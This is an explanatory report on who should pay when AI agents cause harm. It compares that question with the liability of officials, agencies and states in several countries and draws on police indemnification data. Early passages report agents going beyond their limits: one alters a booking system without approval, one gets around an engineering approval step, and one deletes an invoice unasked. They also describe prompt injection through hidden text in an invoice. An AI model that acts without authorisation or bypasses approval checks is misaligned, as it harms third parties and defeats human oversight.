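# Who should pay for harm done by AI agents: lessons from the liability of officials, agencies and states

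## Who is involved when an AI agent causes harm, and what does liability mean?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as sending payments or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. An agent has no money and cannot be sued, but several parties had some control over the outcome: the company that trained the underlying AI model, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the person who gave it the task. Legislatures and courts must choose which of them pays. Their choice affects whether victims are compensated and how hard companies try to prevent the next accident. Governments have long faced a similar problem. When a police officer wrongly injures someone, the officer, the police agency or the state may have to pay, depending on the country.

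Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce language, with ordinary software tools. The model works out the steps toward a goal and selects a tool for each, and the tool carries out the step, for instance by updating a database or submitting a payment form. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group from the country's legal community identified the features that matter for liability: agents work with reduced human intervention, plan and change their plans when a first attempt fails, and act directly on other systems. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but may learn of an agent's mistake only after the agent has acted.

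An Australian incident in August 2026 had all of these features. A user wanted a place in a gym class. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, the agent altered the gym's booking system without the user's approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. That customer had never dealt with the agent or its user. The stakes were small in this case but much larger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

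### A misdirected payment and the parties behind it

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, and the agent runs on a model that another company trained. An employee tells the agent to pay a client's supplier, but it sends the client's money to the wrong account. By the time anyone notices, the owner of that account has emptied it.

The example is invented but realistic. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, a collection of practitioners' stories, Aaron Harris of the accounting-software company Sage described an experimental agent that kept the books of a fictional business. The agent classified two invoices as duplicates and deleted one without asking. Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, had an agent that mistook legitimate purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. Choi had given it read-only access, so its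 error went no further than a recommendation.

In the bookkeeping case, the firm is the deployer, the employee is the user, and the client is the injured third party. The table, based on IMDA's list of actors, shows what each can usually do.

| Party | In the example | What it controls | What it usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Training, safety testing, limits on what the model will do, disclosure of known weaknesses | How the firm sets up the agent and what employees ask of it |
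| Deployer | The bookkeeping firm | The agent's tools and permissions, approval steps, monitoring, the choice of which work to hand over | The model's training and inner workings |
| User | The employee | The wording of the task, the documents supplied, any checks the firm asks for | Weaknesses that the developer or the firm knows about and has not passed on |
| Injured third party | The client | Little beyond the choice of bookkeeper | Nearly everything above |

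The same wrong payment could have different causes. A fraudster may have hidden text in an emailed invoice telling the agent to use a new account number. This trick is called prompt injection, and better training might have made the model less likely to follow the hidden instructions. The firm may have let the agent pay unfamiliar accounts without human approval. Or the employee may have attached an old invoice with out-of-date bank details. Two of these could easily have happened at once, in which case a precaution by either party might have prevented the loss.

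In practice, the chain of actors is often longer. IMDA's working document lists nine kinds of actor, including suppliers of individual tools and companies that assemble agents and sell them ready-made. If the bookkeeping firm had bought its agent from one of these companies, the two would share the controls listed in the deployer's row, and the firm might have only a few settings to adjust.

Nobody in the chain sees all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a business at the end of the chain may not know the risks it is running. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only once the agent is in use, because they come from the way components interact. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues,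 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found a similar division of knowledge in products that let businesses build their own agents. The business cannot inspect the model's behaviour from the inside, and the platform cannot anticipate every use. Nearly all the agents in the survey relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a weakness in one developer's models can affect the products of many deployers.

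Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that a well-trained model "can still be exploited" through poor configuration or an overly permissive tool. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an obvious interest in spreading responsibility beyond the model, but the point is sound. In the case of Choi's read-only agent, the model's judgment was wrong, but a permission setting kept the error from doing any harm.

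It can also be hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has one of the instruction, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the limits of the task. Google's payment protocol for agents can supply some of the missing links, but Luitel points out that it does not settle who bears the loss. The same problem can also arise inside a single firm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, describes several agents that together approve payments. When an error occurs, the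 fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused it.

### What the client could claim, and from whom

The client's most direct claim is probably against the firm for breach of contract, since the firm agreed to handle the client's money properly. But the terms of that contract may limit what the firm owes. A contract also generally binds only the parties who made it, and the client has none with the model developer. Outside contract, the client must rely on tort law (the rules on civil wrongs) and on any statute that covers the case.

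**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The client must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. In a claim against the firm, the client might argue that no sensible bookkeeper lets software pay a new account unchecked, and that a check would have caught the error. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, as some of IMDA's group stressed. This would weaken any reply from the firm that nobody predicted this particular error, since misdirected payments are an obvious risk of an agent that sends money.

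A negligence claim against the developer is harder. The developer and the client are strangers, and a judge may hesitate to impose a duty of care toward everyone the model might affect. Common-law courts are also wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss. Even if the court recognized a duty, the client would have to show which tests or safeguards a reasonable developer would have added, and standards in the field are still forming.

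**Strict liability** is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. If a statute made deployers strictly liable for misdirected payments, the client would have to prove that the firm's agent caused the loss, but the quality of the firm's approval procedure would no longer matter. This makes a difference when good precautions fail. IMDA's group heard of a coding agent that needed approval from the head of engineering before releasing a software fix. The head was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the restriction. If the bookkeeping agent got around a sensible approval step in the same way, a negligence claim might leave the client with nothing. Under strict liability, the client would be compensated, provided that the party named in the statute could pay.

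**Product liability** is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. Lawyers usually class it as strict because the victim need not prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove a defect. In practice, asking whether a design was defective can come close to asking whether the maker designed it with care. The client might argue that a model is defective if it treats text in an invoice as a command. However, legal systems differ on whether such software is a product, and many product liability rules cover injury and damaged property but not money that has gone to the wrong place.

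**Vicarious liability** makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another. If the employee carelessly attached the old invoice, the firm must pay for that negligence even if its own procedures were sound. If the agent made the mistake and the employee did nothing wrong, the firm is not vicariously liable, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The client would have to show that the firm itself was negligent, or persuade a court or legislature to treat the agent as if it were an employee.

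The other two terms concern how many parties the client can pursue and who finally bears the loss. Suppose a court finds both the firm and the developer at fault. Under **joint and several liability**, the client may collect the whole loss from either. If it collects from the firm, the firm has **recourse**, a right to recover the developer's share. IMDA's group discussed a similar scheme for agents, in which one designated company would pay first and then seek contributions from others in the chain. The victim would not have to argue over shares, but the companies still would, with costly technical evidence, and someone would have to decide which company pays first.

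An **indemnity** is a promise or duty to cover what another party must pay in damages. The developer might promise to cover the firm's losses from faults in the model. Or the firm might promise to cover claims against the developer that arise from the firm's use of the agent. IMDA's group expected stronger parties to use their contract terms to shift risk to parties further down the supply chain. Either way, the client can still sue the same defendants. **Immunity**, by contrast, bars a claim against a party that would otherwise be liable. If a legislature gave model developers immunity, the client could prove that the developer had been careless and still recover nothing from it.

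### Compensation and deterrence

The two main aims of liability are to compensate victims and to deter harm by giving those who could prevent it a reason to do so. For compensation, it hardly matters whether the firm, the developer or an insurer pays the client. For deterrence, the cost has to fall on a party that could have taken a useful precaution, and that party has to expect it.

A public fund that reimbursed every victim out of general taxation would compensate them fully but would not deter anyone from causing harm. A less extreme rule can have the same weakness. Suppose a flaw in the model caused the payment to go astray, and the bookkeeping firm must always repay its client and cannot recover the money from anyone else. The client gets its money back, and the firm may add an approval step, which would help somewhat. But the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, pays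 nothing, so the rule gives it no reason to fix the flaw.

The market might still put some pressure on the developer, if firms that keep paying for a model's mistakes switch to a safer one. To do that, they need to know which models and agents are safer. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents they studied and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Buyers can learn from their own losses, but a small bookkeeping firm will see few of them and may not be able to tell whether the model or the setup was at fault.

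A penalty can also give a company a reason to take care without compensating the victim. When a regulator fines a company, the money normally goes to the state and the client is no better off. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* treats fines and civil damages together as ways to make companies bear the cost of AI harms. Both encourage companies to take care, but only damages repay the victim.

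Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how strict liability would affect incentives. Some worried that users would grow careless if they no longer bore the cost of mistakes, which is plausible for an employee who can skip a check at no risk. Others objected that strict liability would treat companies that invest in testing and guardrails exactly like those that do not. This objection seems overstated, because although a careful company would still pay for the accidents it fails to prevent, it would have fewer to pay for if its precautions work.

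### The same question in government

Suppose a police officer uses unlawful force during an arrest. The officer decided to use force, but the police agency recruited, trained and equipped the officer and wrote the rules on when force is allowed, and the state set the budget and the legal powers. The injured person may not know which of them failed, and the officer may be unable to afford the damages. Lawmakers can let the victim sue the officer, give the officer immunity, make the agency or the state pay in the officer's place, or have the state pay and then try to recover the money from the officer. These are the devices from the bookkeeping case, and legal systems combine them in different ways.

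States were deciding who pays for harm done by someone acting on another's behalf long before AI agents existed. This has left a record of statutes, judgments and payments, and some evidence of how officials and agencies behaved under different rules. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI agents. The comparison is limited because an official may act differently for fear of a lawsuit, while software has no savings or career to lose. Liability can therefore deter harm only through the companies and people who build the agent, set its permissions and give it work.

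## How do legal systems divide liability among the official, the agency and the state?

*The Tort Liability of Public Authorities in European Law* (della Cananea and Caranta, 2020) compares how lawyers from ten European countries assessed the same case. Two police officers stop a driver, Agatha, and roughly order her to get out and show her papers. She protests and refuses. Without giving the warning that police rules require, one officer twists her arm into a lock and permanently injures her elbow. Most of the lawyers expected Agatha to recover some money, but the defendant varied by country. In Austria, Hungary and Switzerland, she could sue only a public body. In Romania, she could sue the officer, with the police department vicariously liable. In Italy, the officers might be directly liable because they had ignored their own guidelines.

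Germany, France, England and the United States have quite different rules on who is liable for an injury like Agatha's.

### Germany moves the official's liability to the state

Section 839 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, makes an official personally liable for intentionally or negligently breaching an official duty toward the victim. Article 34 of the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, transfers that liability to the state or other public body that the official serves. The victim has no claim against the official (Magnus, 2016, *Germany*), but the state may seek to recover what it paid from an official who acted with intent or gross negligence.

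If the stop took place in Bavaria, Agatha would sue the state of Bavaria. She would have to show that an officer was at fault, because the state only takes over a liability that the code first places on the official. She could probably show this, since Bavarian police law requires a warning before the use of force, and the German contributors to della Cananea and Caranta's book thought the armlock was probably disproportionate. They expected a court to award her medical costs and damages for pain, less a deduction because she had disobeyed the order. The police could argue that a warning would not have changed her mind, but they would have to prove it.

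Liability also passes to the state when an officer abuses the job out of spite or for private gain. German courts treat such an officer as still carrying out official tasks, so the state pays the victim and can then seek to recover the money from the officer. Article 34 does not apply to an act that happened while the officer was on duty but had no real connection with the task.

Under Section 839, the state also owes nothing to a victim who could have prevented the loss by challenging an official decision but carelessly failed to do so. This rule hardly matters for a sudden injury like Agatha's, which no appeal could have prevented. But a business that accepts an unlawful ban on its product and later sues for lost profits can lose its claim.

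In 1981 the federal parliament passed a statute to replace this two-step construction with direct state liability. The Constitutional Court struck it down the next year because the federation had no power to pass it. A constitutional amendment gave the federation that power in 1994, but section 839 and Article 34 still apply.

### France separates the official's fault from the fault of the service

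French law on state liability goes back to two 1873 decisions by the Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether the ordinary or the administrative courts should hear a case. In one, *Blanco*, a wagon from a state tobacco factory had run over a child. The court held that the state's liability follows its own rules rather than the Civil Code, and that it is "neither general nor absolute" (quoted in Ștefan (2026), *Administrative Responsibility for the use of AI in Public Administration*). Administrative judges have developed those rules case by case since then.

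*Pelletier*, decided a few months later, concerned a newspaper that the authorities had seized under martial law, and it distinguished two kinds of fault. A **personal fault** is conduct so serious, or so clearly private in motive, that a court can treat it as separate from the job. The official pays, and the ordinary courts hear the claim. A **service fault** is a failure in how the public service worked, even if a particular employee committed it. The state or other public body pays, and the administrative courts hear the claim.

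Applied strictly, this division would have hurt the victims of the worst conduct, since they could sue only an official who might have no money. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, addressed this in stages. In *Anguet* (1911), a post office had closed its public exit early. A customer tried to leave through the staff area, and employees threw him out so violently that he broke a leg. The employees had committed a personal fault, but the early closing was a service fault, so the customer could claim from the state. In *Lemonnier* (1918), a mayor had let a shooting contest continue after warnings that bullets were reaching a public path, and one hit a woman walking there. The Conseil d'État went further than in *Anguet* and held that a single act could make both the mayor and the town liable.

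Later decisions extended the state's liability to almost any personal fault with some link to the service, including misuse of a police gun or confidential files. According to the French contributors to della Cananea and Caranta's book, only acts done for purely personal reasons, such as revenge, now fall outside it. They advised Agatha to sue only the state, to avoid the cost of a second lawsuit and the risk that the officers could not pay. Because she had refused to obey, they expected her to recover only about three-quarters or four-fifths of her loss.

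Once the victim has been paid, a French administrative court can divide the final cost between the official and the state according to each side's share of the blame. In *Laruelle* (1951), a soldier had borrowed an army car for a private trip and injured a pedestrian. The Conseil d'État let the state recover from him what it had paid, abandoning an older rule against such claims. In *Delville*, decided the same day, a ministry driver had caused an accident while drunk, but the truck's brakes were also defective. The driver, who had paid the victim in full, recovered half from the state.

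French law also makes the state pay in some cases where nobody was at fault. Jean-Bernard Auby, in the same book, divides these cases into activities that create a special risk and lawful decisions that impose an abnormal loss on a few people. Police use of firearms belongs to the first group. Since a 1949 decision, a bystander whom the police accidentally shoot has not had to prove fault, though the person they were aiming at still does. The usual justification is that everyone benefits from policing, so everyone should share the cost when it injures someone at random. Agatha could not rely on this rule, because she was the person the officers meant to restrain.

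### England keeps the official liable and adds the employer

The English jurist A. V. Dicey held that everyone, whatever their rank, was "subject to the ordinary law of the realm". Carol Harlow's chapter comparing France with the United Kingdom recounts how this principle made officials answerable to the ordinary courts, supposedly like any private person. An official who injures someone without legal authority is personally liable.

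The Crown, meaning central government here, was long immune from claims in tort. Victims sued the official, and the department usually paid voluntarily. When nobody knew which official was responsible, the department might nominate one for the victim to sue. The House of Lords criticized this practice in 1946 because a court could not properly hold someone liable who had done nothing wrong. The Crown Proceedings Act, passed the following year, makes the Crown liable for torts committed by its servants and agents, much as a private employer would be, but generally only if the victim could also have sued the servant. The servant remains liable as well.

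Police officers are not Crown servants, so a separate statute covers them. Under section 88 of the Police Act 1996, the chief constable is liable for torts that officers commit in performing their functions, and the damages come out of the police fund.

Gordon Anthony, who answered for the United Kingdom, called Agatha's case "very straightforward". She could sue the officers and their chief constable for battery, which covers direct and intentional physical contact without consent. She would not have to prove carelessness. The police would have to show legal authority for the force, which would be difficult because they had ignored their own rules. She could also claim under the Human Rights Act 1998, but the time limit is shorter.

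English law gives less help to people harmed by a bad decision. An unlawful decision is not in itself a tort, so a company that loses money because a regulator wrongly suspended its product must show negligence, breach of a statutory duty, or an abuse of power in bad faith to recover its loss. Courts are reluctant to find that a regulator owed a duty of care to one company when Parliament gave it powers to protect the public. The company may have to hope for a voluntary payment or an ombudsman's recommendation. In France, an unlawful decision normally counts as a fault, so the company could claim for any loss the decision caused.

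### American suits against state and local officials

If Agatha's officers worked for an American city, her main claim would be under section 1983, part of a statute that Congress passed in 1871 to deal with racial violence that Southern states had failed to stop. The section, titled *Civil action for deprivation of rights* in the U.S. Code, applies to "every person" who, acting under the authority of state law, "subjects, or causes to be subjected" someone to a violation of federal rights. She would sue the individual officer and would have to show that the armlock was unreasonable force under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment.

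Agatha would then face **qualified immunity**, a defence created by the Supreme Court and not mentioned in section 1983. An official owes no damages unless the conduct violated a right that was already "clearly established". Courts usually look for an earlier decision on closely similar facts. If no court had already ruled against using an armlock on a driver who refused an order without fighting back, Agatha could prove that the officer violated her rights and still recover no damages.

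Qualified immunity remained in force in 2026 despite attacks on it. In June the Supreme Court refused to block a suit against a former Los Angeles officer who had killed a man holding a knife, as Officer.com reported in *Supreme Court Says Former Los Angeles Police Officer May be Sued* (2026). Other officials fared better. Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticized her colleagues' choice of which immunity rulings to overturn, according to Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026). In October the Court left in place a ruling that gave immunity to an Alabama sheriff's deputy who had allegedly killed a passenger in a crash while drunk and off duty, according to Law360's *Justices Pass On Fatal Drunk-Driving Qualified Immunity Case*.

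A private employer is normally vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, but under section 1983 a city is not. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city pays only when its own policy or custom caused the violation. The Court relied partly on the statute's words "subjects, or causes to be subjected", which it took to require some act by the city itself. A written rule or a decision by a senior official with final authority can be enough. A claim about poor training succeeds only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is much harder to prove than negligence. In Agatha's case, the police rules required a warning, so the written policy would help the city. She would need evidence that supervisors routinely let officers ignore that policy.

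A city cannot claim qualified immunity for its own policies. But if the officers were state troopers, Agatha could not use section 1983 to get damages from the state itself, because a state is not a "person" under the statute.

Together, these rules mean that neither the officer nor the city owes the victim anything under section 1983 when the law is unclear and the officer was not following a city policy. When the officer loses, the city usually pays through an indemnity, although section 1983 does not require it to.

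### American suits over federal officials

Section 1983 covers people acting under state law. Smith (2026) points out in *Will the Supreme Court Finally Dismantle Bivens's House of Cards?* that it does not cover federal agents. For most injuries federal agents cause, the victim has to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946.

Before that Act, sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent, protected the United States from such claims. A victim could only ask Congress to pass a private bill awarding compensation. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, report that these bills took up much of Congress's time and struck many people as unfair and political. Under the Act, the United States is liable for its employees' torts roughly as a private employer would be in the state where the injury happened. But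 it is not strictly liable, even where a private company would be under state law, according to a 2001 report by the Congressional Research Service.

In January 1988, the Supreme Court limited federal employees' personal immunity in *Westfall v. Erwin*, and Congress responded within the year with the Westfall Act. Under the Act, if the Attorney General certifies that an employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as the defendant. The victim can challenge the certification in court. If it stands, the claim against the employee ends, even if an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act then defeats the claim against the government. In findings that appear in the U.S. Code's *Federal Tort Claims Act*, Congress compared the government's responsibility with that of an ordinary employer at common law. But at common law the victim can sue both the employee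 and the employer, while the Westfall Act leaves only the claim against the government.

The federal government also has no right of recourse against the employee, because the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1954. The agency doesn't normally pay either, because the money for court judgments and most settlements comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress set up for claims against the United States. An agency whose employees keep injuring people may therefore see little effect on its budget.

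The most important exception to the government's liability covers **discretionary functions**. The United States does not pay for harm caused by decisions that involve judgment or choice, which in principle means choices about policy. Another exception bars claims for certain intentional torts, including battery. In 1974, after federal agents had raided the homes of innocent families in Illinois, Congress narrowed this exception to allow such claims when a law enforcement officer committed the tort. Without that change, Agatha could not sue over a federal agent's armlock.

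*Martin v. United States* concerned how these exceptions fit together. In 2017, FBI agents looking for gang members near Atlanta followed a GPS device to the wrong address. They broke down the Martin family's door, set off a stun grenade, handcuffed one resident and held others at gunpoint. They realized their mistake when an agent saw the house number on a piece of mail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), the appeals court rejected the family's negligence claims because the agents had used discretion in preparing the raid. It rejected the claims of intentional wrongdoing because it found that the agents had been carrying out federal policy and had complied with federal law.

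The Supreme Court revived the case in June 2025. It unanimously rejected the federal-policy defence but held that the 1974 change overrides only the exception for intentional torts. A victim of police violence can still lose if the officer's choice counts as a discretionary function. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Federal Tort Claims Act*, most courts consider the exception for intentional torts first, then the one for discretionary functions, and only then whether a private person would be liable under state law. The justices left the lower court to decide whether choosing how to find a house is discretionary. Justice Sotomayor doubted that it is, because the agents' choices did not look like policy judgments. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act* argues that courts have applied the discretionary-function exception far more broadly than Congress intended, and that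 the result now depends on where the victim sues. The group campaigns against official immunities and took the Martin case to the Supreme Court, but the justices also acknowledged that lower courts disagree.

The Westfall Act does not bar suits against federal officials who violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court allowed one in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), after federal narcotics agents searched a man's home, but it has since refused nearly every request to extend that ruling. In the latest test, *Nielsen v. Watanabe*, a prisoner in Honolulu alleges that he had a fractured tailbone after an assault and that a prison nurse gave him over-the-counter painkillers instead of sending him to hospital, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Looks to Expand Its Empire of Impunity*.

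At the hearing in November 2026, the nurse asked the Court to overrule *Bivens* altogether, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Weighs Ending Decades-Old Bivens Doctrine*. *Supreme Court poised to weaken key check on federal abuse* (Yemi, 2026) reported that the justices seemed ready to reject the prisoner's claim but not to overrule *Bivens*. The case was apparently still undecided on 24 November, when Schlanger (2026) argued in *Could this be the end of Bivens?* that it would be up to Congress to restore accountability for unconstitutional conduct by federal officials.

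### Reforms in Colorado and New Mexico

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, two states passed laws that let people bring claims in state court that qualified immunity might defeat under section 1983. Plaintiffs can still bring the federal claim as well.

Within weeks, Colorado passed a statute that lets a victim sue a police officer for violating the state constitution's bill of rights, and the officer cannot plead qualified immunity. The employer must normally cover the damages. But if the employer finds that the officer did not have a good-faith and reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, the officer must pay 5 percent of the judgment or settlement or $25,000, whichever is less. The cap takes effect above $500,000, so the officer's share of a $2 million judgment is $25,000, or 1.25 percent. If the officer cannot pay, the employer or its insurer covers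 that share too. The employer need not cover the damages if the officer was convicted of a crime for the conduct, unless the employer helped to cause the violation.

Under New Mexico's Civil Rights Act of 2021, the victim sues the public body, not the individual official, for a violation of rights under the state constitution. The public body cannot claim qualified immunity, and the victim does not have to meet *Monell*'s requirement to show that a policy or custom was to blame. The Act initially capped recovery at $2 million per claimant for each event, including lawyers' fees, and the cap rises with the cost of living.

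### Agatha's injury under each set of rules

The table assumes that the officer was on duty and used more force than the situation called for.

| Where the officer worked | Whom Agatha sues | What she must prove | Who finally pays | When nobody pays her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The state | An officer intentionally or negligently breached a duty toward her | The state, or the officer through recourse after intent or gross negligence | No officer was at fault |
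| France | The state; also the officer for a personal fault | A service fault, or a personal fault with a link to the service | The state, the officer or both, according to their shares of the blame | There was no fault, and no rule on liability without fault applies |
| England | The chief constable, the officer or both | Direct and intentional physical contact without her consent | Usually the police fund | The police show that the force was lawful |
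| An American city, under section 1983 | The officer; also the city if its policy or custom caused the injury | Unreasonable force, and a clearly established right if the officer claims immunity | Legally the officer, but usually the city through an indemnity | The officer has immunity and no city policy or custom was to blame |
| An American federal agency | The United States | A tort under the law of the state where it happened | The federal treasury, with no recourse | An exception applies, such as the one for discretionary functions |
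| Colorado | The officer | A violation of the state constitution | The employer, except for the officer's capped share after a finding of bad faith | There was no violation, or a convicted officer has lost the indemnity and has no money |
| New Mexico | The public body | A violation of the state constitution | The public body, up to the limit | There was no violation |

The systems differ most when the law was unclear at the time of the injury. Suppose a court decides only after Agatha's injury that this kind of armlock is unlawful. Under section 1983, the officer would probably have immunity. Colorado and New Mexico no longer allow that defence, and in England an honest mistake about the law does not excuse a battery. A French administrative court would generally treat the illegality itself as a fault.

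German law is closer to the American federal rule than Germany's constitution might suggest. An official who studied the question carefully and adopted a defensible reading of the law has usually not been negligent, even if a court later disagrees. The state takes over only the official's liability, so in that case it owes nothing under section 839 either.

### Why legislatures and courts protect officials

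The simplest reason to make the state liable is that officials often cannot pay. The Conseil d'État extended the state's liability to officials' personal faults to protect victims from this risk. Contino and Kuersten make a similar point about federal employees, whom an American court has called potentially "judgment-proof", meaning they may have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe. This is a reason to give the victim a defendant who can pay, but it does not explain why the official should be released from liability.

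The usual argument for releasing officials from liability is that fear of it makes them timid. A justified arrest mostly benefits the public and doesn't raise the officer's salary, but the officer might lose a house over a wrongful one. In 1949 the American judge Learned Hand argued that even honest officials would do their jobs less vigorously if they had to defend themselves in court whenever someone accused them of malice. He thought it better to leave some victims of dishonest officials without a remedy. When the Supreme Court set out the modern form of qualified immunity in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), it added that lawsuits take officials away from their work and may discourage able people from public service.

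English judges have used the same argument to limit negligence claims. The mother of a serial killer's last victim sued the police for failing to catch him sooner. The House of Lords rejected her claim in 1988, partly because the judges were concerned that liability would make detectives work defensively. The Supreme Court limited this argument in 2018. Officers had knocked over a 76-year-old woman while arresting a suspected drug dealer in a busy street, and the Court held that they owed passers-by the same duty of care as anyone else would.

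The next section examines the evidence on whether officials really become timid. Even if they do, the argument only supports sparing the individual official from paying. German law does this for ordinary negligence by making the state pay the victim instead. Qualified immunity blocks damages claims against the officer, so the victim bears the loss unless another claim is available. Its defenders can reply that being sued is a burden even when somebody else pays. That is true, but an officer may also have to testify when the state is the only defendant.

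Denying compensation altogether requires an argument about the agency as well. Dari-Mattiacci, Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar (2010) argue in *State Liability* that liability could make a whole agency hold back, because senior officials may worry about what damages will do to their budgets. Liability for failing to act would have to balance the harm from excessive caution, which they consider very unlikely. Contino and Kuersten describe a similar worry behind the Federal Tort Claims Act, that officials would base decisions on the government's exposure to damages instead of the merits. They also point to the expense, since by their count the United States paid about $525 million in claims under the Act in the 2022 fiscal year.

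The exception for discretionary functions is meant to address this problem, and it also keeps judges from reopening policy choices through damages claims. It makes sense for a decision about how many safety inspectors to employ, but much less for the raid on the Martin family, because requiring agents to check the house number seems unlikely to interfere with any public policy.

There are also reasons to leave some of the cost with the official. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues argue that making the state pay improves conduct only if the employee who acts also feels the pressure. But public employers may be unable to cut pay or withhold a promotion that depends on seniority, and criminal law deals only with the worst cases. An agency that faces damages may also conceal what happened. However, if someone reviews the claims, a central government can learn from them which local bodies are doing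 badly.

Recourse is one way to keep some of that pressure on the individual. The state pays for ordinary mistakes and the official pays for serious misconduct, but only if the government is willing to pursue its own employee. Colorado's rule has a similar weakness, because the employer decides whether the officer acted in bad faith. Finding bad faith can save the employer at most $25,000, and it requires the employer to admit that its officer had no reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful.

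## How do officials and agencies behave under each arrangement?

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, noticed that judges kept limiting liability to protect officers' savings, although nobody had checked nationally whether officers paid. Her paper *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined six years of payments by 44 of the largest American police agencies. The largest contribution from any officer that she could confirm was $25,000, which is also the most that Colorado's statute makes an officer pay after a finding of bad faith.

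### Officers almost never pay

Schwartz requested records from the country's 70 largest police agencies and from 70 smaller ones. She obtained usable answers about 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones, which together employed about a fifth of all American officers. Between 2006 and 2011, plaintiffs received money in roughly 9,225 civil rights cases involving the large agencies. Officers contributed in about 0.41 percent of those cases, and paid at most about $171,000 of the roughly $735 million that plaintiffs received, or 0.02 percent. Officers in the smaller agencies paid nothing.

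Nearly all the officers who paid worked for New York City, where 35 officers paid a median of $2,125. At that rate, only about one New York officer in 308 would have to pay anything in a twenty-year career. Governments covered the damages even when a statute or their own policy forbade it, and even after firing or prosecuting the officer.

The figures are not exact, because at least 19 of the large agencies kept no records of these decisions and answered from memory, and Schwartz had to estimate some of the totals. She calculated that the results would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change her conclusion. This seems right, since even with a tenfold error officers would be paying only 0.2 percent. Older, smaller studies of lawsuits in Connecticut and Los Angeles had similar findings.

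Naming the officer as a defendant can still reduce what the victim receives. Schwartz found several cases in which government lawyers obtained a smaller settlement or lower punitive damages by suggesting that the officer would have to pay, and the government then paid anyway. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish the defendant, and juries and judges may hesitate to impose them on someone with a modest salary.

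Federal practice is similar. In *The Myth of Personal Liability*, Pfander, Reinert and Schwartz (2020) studied 171 successful *Bivens* suits against employees of the Federal Bureau of Prisons over about ten years. Employees or their insurers paid in eight of them, contributing about $61,000 of the $18.9 million total, or 0.32 percent. No supervisor paid anything. Five of the eight payments came from guards who had physically or sexually assaulted prisoners, and the other three followed poor medical care.

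In 40 of the cases, the plaintiff had claims only against individual employees just before the settlement, so the United States was not liable. Government lawyers settled these cases as claims against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, often with no sign that the plaintiff had met the Act's filing requirements, and sometimes after a court had already dismissed the same claim. These agreements put the United States in the employees' place for constitutional claims, as the Westfall Act does for ordinary torts.

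The study covers a single agency, and only cases in which the plaintiff won or settled. Alexander Reinert, who co-wrote it, had represented the plaintiffs in a leading *Bivens* case, but the payment figures come from government files and court records, so his role is little reason to doubt them. Federal officials before the Civil War obtained reimbursement less often, only about 60 percent of the time, according to earlier research that Pfander and colleagues cite.

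This evidence weakens the argument that officials need immunity to protect their homes and savings. Officers may still feel at risk, because they may not know how rarely any of them pays. But if a legislature makes officers liable and changes nothing else, it mostly changes who is named in the lawsuit rather than who pays.

### How much of the cost reaches the agency

If officers don't pay, their agencies might, and an agency can change its training and supervision. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz 2016) examined who paid in 100 cities, counties and states. Half of their police agencies contributed in some way to settlements, judgments or insurance premiums, though many commentators had assumed that the money nearly always came from general public funds.

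However, a payment from an agency's budget does not necessarily leave the agency with less to spend on other things. In many places, the city gives the police a separate sum for lawsuits. The police cannot spend leftover money from that sum on anything else, and the city covers any shortfall. The table gives average yearly amounts from Schwartz's data.

| Agency | Set aside for lawsuits | Cost of lawsuits | Who covered the difference |
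|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Police Department | About $16.5 million | Over $52 million | The city |
| Boston Police Department | About $1.3 million | About three times as much | The city |
| Columbus Police Department | $225,000 | Over $475,000 | The city, unless the police had money to spare |
| Illinois State Police | $50,000 | About $3 million | The agency, partly with money meant for cars and computers |

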